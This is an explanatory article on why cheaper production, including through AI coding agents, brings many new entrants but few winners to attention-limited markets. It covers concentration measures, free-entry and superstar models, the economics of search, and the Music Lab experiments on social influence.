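# Many Entrants, Few Winners: How Cheaper Production Affects Markets Limited by Attention

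## What the pattern is and how it is measured

The journalist Aaron Tilley reported in *The Vibe Coding Effect?* that developers published 84% more new apps on Apple's App Store in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But the total use that new apps drew in their first three months stayed roughly flat, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The likely cause of the increase in new apps is AI coding agents, which write and edit software over many steps from instructions in ordinary language. These agents lower an app's entry cost, which is the cost of making it and putting it on sale. Entry costs have also fallen for recorded music, books, images and AI models. How the makers fare afterwards depends largely on whether users' time and money grow with the supply.

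### Attention as the limit

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the limit on attention in a 1971 essay on the design of organizations. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long passages from it. Simon compared information to rabbits. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce because rabbits eat it, and information similarly "consumes the attention of its recipients". Simon added that recipients bear most of the cost of information, which for a newspaper includes the time it takes to read.

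The same holds for an app. A tool that cuts the time needed to write one from a month to an afternoon does not shorten the time a new user needs to find, install and learn it. An attention-limited market is one in which users' time and attention, rather than the supply of products, limit how much people consume. Simon had management information systems in mind, so applying his idea to consumer markets is an extension. It fits novels, which take hours to read, better than software libraries that other programs load in the background, which need almost no attention from users. Total attention can also grow, for instance when more people buy phones.

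When attention is scarce, it can shift towards new entrants or towards established names, depending on how people find products and how far they copy one another. *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?* (Tan and Netessine, 2013) quotes the economist Hal Varian, who argued in 2006 that because there are only 24 hours in a day, the time young people spend on amateur video is time they cannot spend on Tom Cruise, whose pay might therefore fall. But people who face too many options may stick to the few names they already know, in which case Cruise's pay would rise.

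### Four claims that often travel together

"Many entrants, few winners" contains four claims, and writers often take evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

Growth in entry is the easiest part of the pattern to check. It means only that makers release more products per month or year than they used to, and even this depends on what counts as a product. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports a 67% rise over twelve months in new public repositories (folders of project code) on the code-sharing site GitHub, but warns that such counts do not establish how much additional usable software resulted.

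A second claim is that a smaller share of entrants succeeds. Testing it requires a viability threshold, which is the income or use a product needs to be worth its maker's continued work. A product or maker above the threshold counts as a winner. Nobody can determine the threshold from the data, and a low one gives very different results from a high one. The digital jukebox company Ecast provides an example with about the lowest threshold possible, a single play. Tan and Netessine cite a report that the share of Ecast's music that went unplayed in a quarter rose from 2% to 12% as the catalog grew, so the success rate fell from 98% to 88%. But if the catalog grew by more than about 11%, the number of successes rose.

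A falling success rate doesn't show that the number of winners is fixed, so that claim needs separate evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 entrants succeed, and some years later 90 of 3,000 do. The success rate has dropped from 5% to 3%, but 40 more makers earn a living. The rate matters to a newcomer weighing the odds, while someone asking whether cheap tools have helped more people earn a living in a profession needs the number. Even if that number stays fixed, newcomers may be replacing the old winners one for one.

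The last claim, that the top takes a larger share, can be false while the others are true. Four winners who earn 60, 20, 10 and 5 might come to earn 30, 30, 20 and 15. The leader's share would halve, but there would still be four winners, however many others had entered and failed.

### Ten apps, then twenty

Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2010), in *Long Tails vs. Superstars*, noted that researchers had no consistent metrics for comparing demand for hits with demand for the long tail, the many products that each sell little. The usual measures disagree, as a small hypothetical market shows.

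Suppose ten apps earn 60, 20, 10, 5, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 100, and the viability threshold is an income of 4. Ten more apps then enter. In the first case they earn nothing, and in the second they bring in new spending and earn the same amounts as the first ten.

| | Ten apps | Ten more, earning nothing | Ten more, matching the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 100 | 200 |
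| Winners | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Share of entrants that win | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of the single top app | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Share of the top tenth of apps | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| HHI | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.207 |

The top share is the part of all sales or use that goes to a stated number or percentage of the leading products. Suppose a market has ten apps with a total income of 100, and the top two earn 60 and 20. If ten apps with no income enter, the top tenth grows from one app to two, and its share rises from 60% to 80% even though no seller's income has changed.

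The Gini coefficient measures inequality across all products, from 0, where all earn the same, to 1, where one has everything. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give it as

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{C}\cdot\frac{N-k+\frac{1}{2}}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of products, *C* their total income and *c*₍ₖ₎ the income of the *k*th from the bottom. For the ten apps the sum comes to 0.132 and the coefficient to 0.74. Ten zeros leave every numerator as it was but double the *N* underneath, so the sum halves and the coefficient climbs to 0.87. With ninety zeros it would be 0.97. Hurley and Rickard, who borrow the language of wealth for a problem in signal processing, list this behavior among the properties a good measure ought to have: adding people with no wealth to a population makes its wealth more unequal. That is reasonable if the newcomers all wanted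 an income. It is less so if many of them wrote an app for their own use and never looked for a buyer.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each product's share of the total. Here the four largest apps contribute 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025, and the six smallest together add less than 0.001, for a total of about 0.413. (Some writers multiply the result by 10,000.) Products with no income add nothing, so the index stays the same however many of them enter. It also barely changes when income shifts among small sellers. If the ten newcomers had taken all 5 units that the six smallest apps earn and split them evenly, those six apps would earn nothing, and the HHI would still round to 0.413.

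Measures of concentration also disagree in real markets. *Heads or tails?* (Given and McCutcheon, 2014) examined a decade of Australian DVD sales in which the number of titles sold each year rose nearly tenfold, then fell by a fifth. The top 20% of titles took 83% of revenue in 2002 and 91% in 2011, while the share of the top 1,000 titles fell from 84% to 53%. The results differ because the top 20% grew from about 1,000 titles to some 7,200. The measures also disagreed for books, but less sharply. In cinemas, where the number of films grew by only a quarter, the choice of measure hardly mattered.

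A rise in a percentage-based top share can reflect more than arithmetic. Tan and Netessine used 100 million ratings from the film-rental company Netflix and counted only films that somebody had rated in the period. The top 20% of those films received 86% of ratings in 2000 and 90% in 2005, while the number of rated films quadrupled. A later film-rental paper with the same title, *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?* (2017), again found that more variety tends to raise concentration, and reported that the arrival of many low-selling titles did not explain it. Added variety reduced demand for every title, but hits lost less than niche films did. The ten-app example excludes such changes in what people watch by construction.

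Growth in total demand distorts the measures in the other direction. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, simulated scientific papers competing for citations. They fixed the odds so that a paper in the top 1% was always 64 times as likely to attract a given citation as one in the bottom 70%, and let only the yearly totals of papers and citations grow as they had in reality. The Gini coefficient and the HHI still fell. Part of the reason is that citations can't be divided, so if 1,000 papers share 500 citations, at least half of the papers get none. Correcting for the bias removed most of the apparent decline in citation inequality. App ratings can't be divided either, so a store where the number of ratings grows faster than the number of apps can look more equal even if users choose exactly as before.

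### Products and the platforms that sell them

Concentration among products is separate from concentration among platforms, the stores and services through which makers reach buyers. If ten apps have total sales of 100 through one store that keeps 30% of each sale, the store collects 30 whether one app makes all the sales or all ten sell the same amount. The HHI among stores is 1 in both cases, while the HHI among apps is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

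A long tail can therefore be good business for a platform but worth very little to the people whose products are in it. Given and McCutcheon found that about 625,000 books sold at least one copy in Australia in 2011, and that the bottom 500,000 sold an average of five copies each. Those add up to 2.5 million sales for a shop that can list them all cheaply.

Makers form a level between products and platforms, because one maker may own many products. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (open-weight models). It calculated concentration separately for models, developers and countries. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the most popular model had 2.8% of downloads and the most popular developer had 16.4%. All of those downloads went through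 Hugging Face.

### What to count, and for how long

Most studies have no access to makers' accounts and rely on data the platform publishes. Downloads are the most common substitute for use, but many are automated. Longpre and colleagues describe a program that downloads an old language model hardly anyone uses every time the program's developers run automated tests. To limit this effect, they counted at most one download per user per day and, for many comparisons, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half of the catalog but only 2.4% of downloads. By the same arithmetic as in the ten-app example, including those models would raise the Gini coefficient but barely change the HHI.

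Another weakness of ratings is that only some users leave them. Tan and Netessine cite research showing that people are more likely to review products that are already popular, so rating counts will exaggerate the lead of the hits. Demirer and colleagues had to use rating counts for iPhone apps because Apple does not show installs. They caution that neither ratings nor downloads necessarily reflect the value users get, especially from free apps. A user who switches to a better-suited app benefits even if total use stays flat.

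Ranking apps by revenue can reverse their order by downloads, since a free app may have millions of users and no sales while a specialist tool supports itself with a few hundred subscribers. Ranking them by profit can reverse the order again. Profit is the closest measure of viability, but outsiders rarely see it. Cheaper production may also lower the viability threshold. A maker who needed an income of 4 when an app took months of work may accept 1.5 once an AI agent does most of the upkeep. At that threshold, a fifth app in the example becomes a winner without gaining any customers.

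The length of time matters as much as the unit. By the end of December, an app released in early January has had almost twelve months to collect downloads, while one released in early December has had less than one. Newer apps will therefore have fewer total downloads on average even if the market hasn't changed. To correct for this, researchers can compare cohorts, meaning all products released in the same period, over the same length of time after release. Demirer and colleagues followed each month's new apps for three months; Kim and colleagues gave each year's papers two years. Apps also disappear from stores, so a list of the apps on sale today omits part of every earlier cohort. If stores mostly remove apps that nobody uses, the remaining apps will make old cohorts look more successful than they were. Demirer and colleagues therefore worked from repeated snapshots of the catalogs.

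A short window lets researchers include recent cohorts, but it also counts slow starters as failures. Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with windows of four and six years and found largely the same trends. Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data from the period of coding agents, and they acknowledge that adoption may simply be slow.

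## Why cheaper production can add products without adding winners

A fall in entry cost can multiply the number of products even if users spend nothing extra. The simplest explanation rests on free entry: anyone may put a product on sale, and makers keep doing so as long as they expect to earn back their costs. Suppose users spend a fixed total *R* on some kind of app, each app costs *F* to make, and nobody can tell in advance which apps will do well. With *N* apps on sale, every maker expects the average income, *R*/*N*. If that exceeds *F*, more makers enter and the average falls. Entry stops when the two are equal:

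$$\frac{R}{N} = F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{R}{F}$$

If users spend $100 million on apps and an app costs $1,000 to make, makers will release 100,000 apps, which earn $1,000 each on average. If the cost drops to $100 and spending stays the same, they will release a million apps, which earn $100 each on average. This is dilution, a fall in income per product because the number of products grows faster than spending. Makers as a group gain nothing from the cheaper tools, because in both cases they spend the entire $100 million they take in on production.

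### From average income to winners

Few makers earn the average, because a small number of products take most of the income. A common approximation, Zipf's law, gives the product ranked *r* an income proportional to 1/*r*. The second product earns half as much as the first, and the hundredth earns a hundredth as much. Dividing by the sum of all these terms gives each product's share of the total:

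$$\text{share of rank } r = \frac{1}{r\,H_N}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N} \approx \ln N + 0.577$$

The sum is 12.09 for 100,000 products and 14.39 for a million. The 900,000 new products add only 2.30, but all products divide a fixed total, so the share at every existing rank falls by 16%.

Suppose a product needs at least one ten-thousandth of all attention to win, which is worth $10,000 if income is proportional to attention. The winners are then the products with ranks from 1 to 10,000/*H*. Their number falls from 827 when there are 100,000 products to about 695 when there are a million.

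| | 100,000 products | 1,000,000 products |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | $1,000 | $100 |
| Income of the middle-ranked product | $165 | $14 |
| Products earning at least $10,000 (winners) | 827 | about 695 |
| Share of products that win | 0.83% | 0.07% |
| Products that earn back their entry cost | about 8,300 | about 69,500 |
| Share of the top 1% | 62% | 68% |
| Share of the top 1,000 | 62% | 52% |

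The top products' shares can be calculated from the same sums. The first 1,000 terms add up to 7.49, which is 62% of the smaller market's total of 12.09 but only 52% of the larger market's 14.39. The top 1% of the larger market is 10,000 products, whose terms add up to 9.79, or 68% of that market's total.

The fall in winners is small, and it depends on the total users spend staying fixed. If they spent 19% more, there would again be 827 winners among the million products, and if they spent twice as much, there would be about 1,390.

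The number of winners also depends on how steeply income falls with *r*. If income falls with *r* raised to the power 0.8 instead of 1, it is spread more evenly, and the same growth in products cuts the winners from about 845 to 455, because the many small sellers now take a larger share of the total. With a power of 1.2, the number barely changes, from about 555 to 539. Entry may also change the curve itself. If the power were 1.2 before the influx and 1 after it, winners would rise from 555 to 695 with no growth in spending.

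The number of winners depends even more on the threshold for winning. If a product only has to earn back its entry cost, which is now $100, the number of winners rises more than eightfold. This threshold suits a hobbyist who wants to cover expenses. The number of winners falls only when the threshold is based on what a maker needs to live on, which cheaper tools do not change. But if easier upkeep lowers the threshold to $1,000, the larger market has about 6,950 winners.

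### Where the skew comes from

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen attributed the skew to differences in talent combined with cheap copying. As Moshe Adler summarizes the argument in *Stardom and Talent* (2005), a singer on a stage can serve only a limited audience, which leaves listeners for less gifted singers. Once recordings are cheap, everyone can hear the best singer. Small differences in talent can then produce very large differences in income, which is known as the superstar effect.

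An AI coding agent lowers the cost of the first copy of an app, but further copies were already almost free. *The Macroeconomics of Superstars* (Korinek and Ng, 2017) models products like this, with a fixed upfront cost and no cost per additional copy. In the model, the innovator earns superstar profits only if others can be kept from using the innovation. AI coding agents could make that harder by making successful apps easier to imitate.

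Price competition poses a problem for Rosen's account. Adler retells an argument by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot about a market with equal numbers of artists and listeners. In a version with two of each, both listeners value one artist at $1 and the other at $2. Without copying, each artist serves one listener and charges the full value. With free copying, the better artist could serve both listeners, but at $1.50 they would switch to the other artist if that artist charged 25 cents. The better artist can charge no more than $1, and so earns $2 in total, the same as before. The argument is weaker when the audience is much larger than the number of artists, since a $1 advantage over a million listeners is worth $1 million. It also applies less well to free products, because a free app cannot easily undercut another free app. Both apps still take up the user's time, so a slightly better one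 may attract nearly everybody who can tell the difference.

In *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, Perri (2012) questions Rosen's account, arguing that superstar effects also occur in markets without the special cost conditions of Rosen's model and that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings.

Adler proposed in 1985 that stars need not be more talented than other artists. People enjoy an artist more as they learn more about the artist's work, partly by talking with friends and reading the press. Both are easier if the artist is already popular. In Adler's model, consumers first pick at random among equally talented artists. One artist gets slightly more listeners by chance, others switch to join them, and the lead grows. An equally good newcomer cannot win that audience over even by charging less, because a lower price doesn't give listeners more people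 to discuss the newcomer with. Listeners who know the star's work well but barely know the newcomer's will also tend to think the newcomer is worse.

This is one form of cumulative advantage, in which products gain users because they are already popular. A simple random model shows how strong this effect can be. Two equally good apps start with one user each, and each new user picks an app with probability equal to its current share of users. After 1,000 more users, every possible split is equally likely, so there is about a one in five chance that one app has more than 90% of the users. If an equally good third app then enters with one user, it has about a one in a thousand chance of attracting the next user. Real users also respond to quality, and an experiment with an online music market later measured how much popularity alone can change their choices.

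A track record can favor established makers for a different reason. Adler describes a 1988 model by Glenn MacDonald in which some performers perform well more often than others. Those who start badly drop out, so audiences can expect more from a survivor than from an unknown. If cheap tools bring in many weak newcomers, this gap in expectations should widen, which will hurt good newcomers too.

Large prizes may also attract too many contestants. Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that people who chase stardom give up ordinary incomes and sometimes their education. Rosen replied that most of them learn their odds quickly and quit. Cheaper production reduces the cost of each failed attempt, but in the free-entry example the extra attempts use up the whole saving.

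### Spending the savings on quality and promotion

Makers who save on production can spend the money on getting noticed. Suppose each app that costs $1,000 to make also needs $900 of advertising. When the production cost falls to $100, the full cost falls from $1,900 to $1,000, and the number of apps that *R* can support rises from about 53,000 to 100,000 rather than growing tenfold. If competition for users then raises advertising to $1,800 per app, the number returns to about 53,000.

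John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains market concentration by distinguishing two kinds of sunk costs, which are costs a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. Technology sets exogenous sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory, while firms choose how much to spend on endogenous ones, such as advertising or research. When sunk costs are exogenous, a market that grows large relative to them can hold ever more firms with ever smaller shares. When they are endogenous, a larger market gives the leaders reason to spend more, and rivals must match them or stay small, so concentration need not fall towards zero.

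Sutton studied twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested the theory on other data and confirmed most of its predictions. The lowest concentration they found was higher in markets with endogenous sunk costs, and it fell more slowly as markets grew. Román (2010), in *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, found a similar contrast in Chile, where concentration fell with market size in retail trades unlikely to have endogenous costs, but not among supermarkets, which presumably advertise more. None of this evidence concerns digital products, but the logic applies wherever customers respond to advertising or quality.

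Weeds (2011), in *Superstars and the Long Tail*, applied it to media. In the simpler of two models all firms are alike, and each chooses how much to spend on quality. Free entry leads to

$$N = 4t\gamma + 1$$

firms, where *γ* measures the cost of raising quality and *t* measures how strongly consumers hold to their own tastes. If *tγ* is 5, the market has 21 firms. If better editing software halves the cost of quality, it has 11. Each firm invests more once quality is cheaper, and the market can then support fewer of them. Cheaper distribution, by contrast, only lowers prices.

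The second model has two kinds of firm. Untalented firms, such as people who make videos at home, pay a low fixed cost *F* and cannot improve on a basic product. Talented firms, such as studios, pay a higher fixed cost *K* and can then spend more on quality. The number of firms becomes

$$N = 4t\gamma\,\frac{K-F}{K} + 1$$

and each studio's audience is *K*/*F* times that of a home producer. Suppose *tγ* is 10 and *F* falls from half of *K* to a quarter. The number of firms rises from 21 to 31, and a studio's audience goes from twice a home producer's to four times. For one suitable choice of the remaining values, the number of studios drops from 14 to about 3, while the market share of each rises from 5.7% to 9.9%. The tail grows longer and the leaders grow larger at the same time. The remaining studios make no extra profit, however, because free entry leads them to spend their larger revenue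 on quality.

In this model, the effect of cheaper production on the number of firms depends on whose costs fall. If only the studios' fixed cost *K* falls, more studios enter, each displaces more than one home producer, and the total number of firms goes down. If *F* and *K* fall in proportion, the total doesn't change, although *R*/*F* would predict a large increase. An AI tool that lets beginners make a basic app should therefore have a different effect from one that mainly saves money for professional teams.

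Weeds compared the model with sales figures and found that they matched only in part. Film and video seemed to show both a longer tail and stronger top sellers. In recorded music, however, the number of albums selling at least 500,000 copies fell from over a thousand in 2002 to about 600 in 2005, although the model predicts that each talented maker will gain market share. Weeds suggested that piracy might have reduced these makers' investment.

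### Cheaper search can help hits and niches

Users also have search costs, the time and effort they spend finding and judging products. Online stores and search engines reduced these costs over the same years that production became cheaper. In *Search, Design, and Market Structure*, Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat (2012) modeled the effect of lower search costs with the number of firms and total sales fixed, so one firm can gain sales only if another loses them.

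In the model, a consumer looks at one product at a time and pays a small cost to learn its price, its quality and how well it suits them. They buy the product if it is good enough and otherwise look at another. Firms differ in quality, and each chooses between a broad design that few people dislike and a niche design that some love and others hate. High-quality firms choose the broad design because most visitors will buy as long as nothing puts them off. Lower-quality firms do better with a niche design because they need customers who love their product.

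When searching gets easier, consumers become choosier. The best firms gain because consumers who keep looking are more likely to buy from one of them. Middling firms can no longer keep a general audience, so they switch to niche designs and sell fewer units at a higher markup. Some of the customers they lose go to firms that already served niches, so those firms can grow too.

Cheaper search is less certain to help the weakest firms than the strongest. If every firm kept the same design, cheaper search would, in a wide range of cases, help the best firms and never the worst. Bar-Isaac and colleagues also studied a version of their model in which qualities and tastes are evenly spread. They found that the weakest firms are sure to gain if switching to a niche design increases the most a consumer could like a product by more than the quality gap between the best and worst firms. The book market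 probably meets that condition better than markets where shops sell identical goods.

Consumers in this model search at random. Yang (2011), in *Targeted Search and the Long Tail Effect*, instead let them search within the right category, and found that better targeting brings in more products for people with unusual tastes. But in the model of *Consumer Search, Firm Heterogeneity, and Platform Design*, a monopoly platform divides consumer visits among firms, and its most profitable design gives the strongest firms a disproportionate share of the market. Consumers are still better off than they would be without the design.

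A large number of cheap products may also make search harder, if weak products look similar to good ones until someone has tried them. Consumers would then settle sooner for whatever they found first. Harder search would help middling products in the range where easier search hurts them.

### More attempts, better hits

The free-entry example treats additional products as rivals for a fixed sum. The main objection is that some of them will be better than anything users had before. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) makes this case for recorded music, where the number of new products tripled between 2000 and 2008 even though revenue was collapsing.

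Aguiar and Waldfogel argue that the effect of cheaper production depends on how well anyone can predict a hit. Suppose a record label releases every song it expects to earn more than it costs to release. If labels predicted perfectly, a fall in that cost would add only songs that earned less than the lowest-earning existing release. Listeners would gain a little variety but no new hits. If labels often guess wrong, some of the songs they used to reject would have been hits, and cheaper production leads labels to release more of them. Aguiar and Waldfogel call the benefit from these additional releases the long tail in production. The usual long tail, in consumption, comes from giving people access to obscure products that already exist.

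To compare the two, they estimated the appeal of songs from 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries. They then tried to predict the appeal of that year's new songs in the United States from facts known beforehand, such as the artist's past sales and the record label. Their forecast explained only 32% of the variation. They also calculated how much consumer surplus (what buyers were willing to pay beyond the price) would disappear without two-thirds of the new songs.

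Removing the 90,000 songs with the worst forecasts cost listeners $10.09 million, while removing the 90,000 with the worst actual sales cost them $0.51 million. The long tail in production was worth 19.82 times as much as the ordinary long tail. An earlier version of Aguiar and Waldfogel's paper put the ratio at more than 15. The ratio hardly changed when they varied how readily listeners switch between songs, but it depended heavily on the forecast's accuracy. A forecast that explained 43% of the variation would have cut it to about 7.6. Record labels may know things about an artist that the forecast missed, which would make the true ratio lower.

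The absolute gain was small, partly because listeners could choose from more than two million other songs instead. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that listeners gained about $43 million in 2011 from the additional songs, including those released in earlier years. Americans spent $7 billion on recorded music that year.

Aguiar and Waldfogel's cost estimates can also be used to check the formula *R*/*F*, under which entry triples when costs fall to a third. They inferred the cost of entry from what the least promising new song could expect to earn in its first year. Labels can partly tell which songs are weak, and the additional songs had poor prospects, so the cost had to fall about a hundredfold, from roughly $1,800 to $19, for entry to triple. When they assumed instead that nobody can predict a song's success, as the formula does, a fall from about $10,500 to $9,500 was enough, because new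 songs could take most of their sales from the huge stock of older ones and the total available to new songs was far from fixed. A tenfold fall in costs may therefore bring much more or much less than ten times the products.

*The kth-best product*

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) extends the argument to AI tools, which may change the quality of products as well as their number. Suppose the number of books released each month doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, with no change in the spread of quality. A book that beats 90% of the others is as good as before, but it now ranks 200th instead of 100th. The new 100th-best book beats 95% of the others, so it is better than the old one. The same reasoning applies to products at any other rank.

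A fall in average quality reduces this gain. The next table shows the typical quality of a product at a given rank when the number of products triples and quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Quality is in standard deviations above the original average.

| Rank | 1,000 products | 3,000, same average | 3,000, average lower by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.09 | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| 10th | 2.33 | 2.71 | 2.31 |
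| 100th | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.43 |

A fall of 0.31 in the average cancels the gain for the best product, but cancelling the gain for the 100th best takes a fall of 0.55. An influx of weaker work can therefore leave the best product slightly worse while improving the ranks below it. If AI tools instead made books more alike, halving the standard deviation but leaving the average unchanged, the 100th best of 3,000 would score only 0.92.

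These calculations assume lower quality across the whole group. If the original 1,000 books still came out and 2,000 poor ones joined them, the average would drop but the *k*th-best book could not get worse. It could get worse only if established writers produced worse books or fewer of them. Producing fewer would be an example of crowding out, in which existing makers produce or sell less because new products take their buyers or visibility. Reimers and Waldfogel then tested the argument on books released since ChatGPT appeared.

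Readers must also be able to find the better books. In the demand models behind both papers, consumers compare everything on sale without spending any time on it, so an additional product always helps them at least a little, but real consumers have to spend time sifting. Waldfogel (2015), in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, treated the benefit of more music releases as conditional on listeners' ability to sort through them, and pointed to internet radio and online reviews as new ways to do so. Aguiar and Waldfogel reported that independent labels and new artists made up a growing share of the best sellers. This suggests that listeners were still finding good songs, at least when the number of releases had only tripled.

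Even if listeners find the better products, the number of makers who earn a living may not grow. If each new hit replaces an old one in the rankings and earns the same amount, listeners are better off but the number of winners stays the same. That number grows only if the better products attract more spending, or if they spread existing spending more evenly among makers near the threshold for earning a living.

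## An experimental music market

Sales figures alone cannot confirm cumulative advantage, because a song that keeps gaining listeners may be better than its rivals. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) separated the two explanations by running many copies of the same small market at once. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs as free downloads. Between October 2004 and March 2005, it drew 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers and young adults.

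The bands had to be unknown, since a famous name would have attracted listeners by itself. The researchers took a random sample from a site where bands post their music, left out those with a sizable following, and asked two music experts to look over the rest. Neither recognized a band or a song. The researchers used 48 songs because that was the most that fit legibly on one screen.

### Eight worlds and a control group

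The website randomly assigned each new participant to one of nine groups. In eight of them, which the researchers called worlds, participants saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and nobody could see the counts in another world. The ninth group, the control, saw only the names of the bands and songs. Participants clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and then chose whether to download it.

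Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments with this design. In the first, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid in random order with download counts beside them. In the second, with 7,192 people, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable. Each world had about 700 participants, and each control group had about 1,400.

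Salganik and Watts reported the detailed results in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009). Ormerod and Glass later calculated the leading song's share of downloads in every group in *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* (2009). If all 48 songs had been downloaded equally often, each would have had a 2.1% share.

| | Weak display (grid) | Strong display (ranked list) |
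|---|---|---|
| Chance that a participant who saw counts played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that they played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, control group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Leading song's share, control group | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Leading song's share, eight worlds | 5.4% to 9.7% | 12.8% to 19.3% |

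Success was more unequal in all sixteen worlds than in the matching control group. Participants were randomly assigned to see the download counts or not, so the popularity display must have caused the difference. The display mainly moved downloads from some songs to others, since the number of downloads per participant changed little. In the first experiment, participants who saw counts downloaded an average of 1.2 songs, compared with 1.1 in the control group. In the second, the averages were 1.4 and 1.5.

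The comparison between the weak and strong displays is less reliable. The two experiments ran one after the other with different participants, 36% of whom were female in the first and 74% in the second. The ranked list also changed two things at once, by showing songs' counts and moving popular songs to the top of the page. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, cite later research in which an item's position had twice the effect of social influence.

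Nobody paid for a song, and no band had an established reputation. *Of Songs and Men*, a paper that models the experiment, treats these features as strengths because they rule out explanations based on listeners' budgets or earlier opinions. They also make Music Lab different from a shop, where prices might lead people to rely more on popularity or to sample more carefully before they buy. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and the press add to it.

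### How far appeal decided a song's fate

Running eight worlds also let the researchers measure luck. They defined a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads between pairs of worlds. In both experiments, songs' shares varied more between worlds than between two random halves of the control group. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the strong display than with the weak one, although this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.06).

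A song's appeal, measured by its share of downloads in the control group, still affected its success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank across the eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. Averaging over eight worlds cancels out much of the luck, but a band releases a song in a real market only once.

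Salganik and Watts tested how much a perfect audience survey would help a record company forecast market shares in the worlds with the strong display. A forecast that gave every song an equal share had a total error of 0.77, out of a maximum of 2. Using the control group's shares instead cut the error to 0.65, a reduction of only 16%. This probably understates the value of knowing listeners' tastes. The counts widened the gaps between songs' shares, so a forecaster who allowed for that should have done better.

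Appeal mattered more in a third experiment, whose 2,930 participants were older and more international. The same kind of forecast reduced the error by 38%. These participants played about twice as many songs each, and Salganik and Watts suspected that this kept good songs from going unnoticed. Results from one audience did not help predict success with the other. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in the second experiment, but fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third. Differences in taste explain some of this gap, since the two control groups also disagreed about the songs.

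Early downloads often determined which song finished first. Ormerod and Glass examined each world when downloads first became noticeably lopsided. In four of the eight worlds with the strong display, one song was already the sole leader at that point, after 4% to 5% of all downloads, and it went on to finish first. No early leader finished first in either control group.

According to research that Epstein and colleagues summarize, the counts influenced which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If so, a newcomer's main difficulty is getting the first listen, as one would expect when attention is scarce.

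This kind of luck weakens Aguiar and Waldfogel's argument that releasing more songs turns up better ones. If a song wins because a few early visitors happened to click on it, extra releases give more bands a chance of winning but don't give listeners a better winner. If the sales figures behind their estimate partly reflect lucky starts, the estimated gain from extra releases will be too high.

### False popularity

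Salganik and Watts next tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a study with 12,207 participants, they inverted the popularity ranking of songs in an online market, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, and then let new participants choose. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

The very best songs were an exception and recovered their popularity in the long run, as Epstein and colleagues recount. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes one way this could happen. Many people follow the crowd, but some choose the better option even when it is less popular. Their choices raise its count, which gives later visitors more reason to choose it, until it overtakes the favorite.

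The false ranking also reduced total downloads, probably because it sent people to songs they didn't want and many left without trying others. A misleading chart can therefore shrink the market as well as shift downloads to the wrong songs.

### Early success at random

Music Lab was an artificial market, so it could not show whether a small early lead matters on a working website. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues tested this on four sites by giving randomly chosen people a head start. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, quotes their results at length.

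On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the team picked 200 new projects that had no backers and donated to 100 of them. Afterwards, 70% of those 100 projects received money from somebody else, compared with 39% of the other projects. They averaged 2.49 later donations, and the others averaged 1.11. On Epinions, a product review site, the team took 305 good but unrated reviews and rated some of them "very helpful". Two weeks later, those reviews had received an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the others. Productive Wikipedia editors who received an award from the team also later received more awards from fellow editors.

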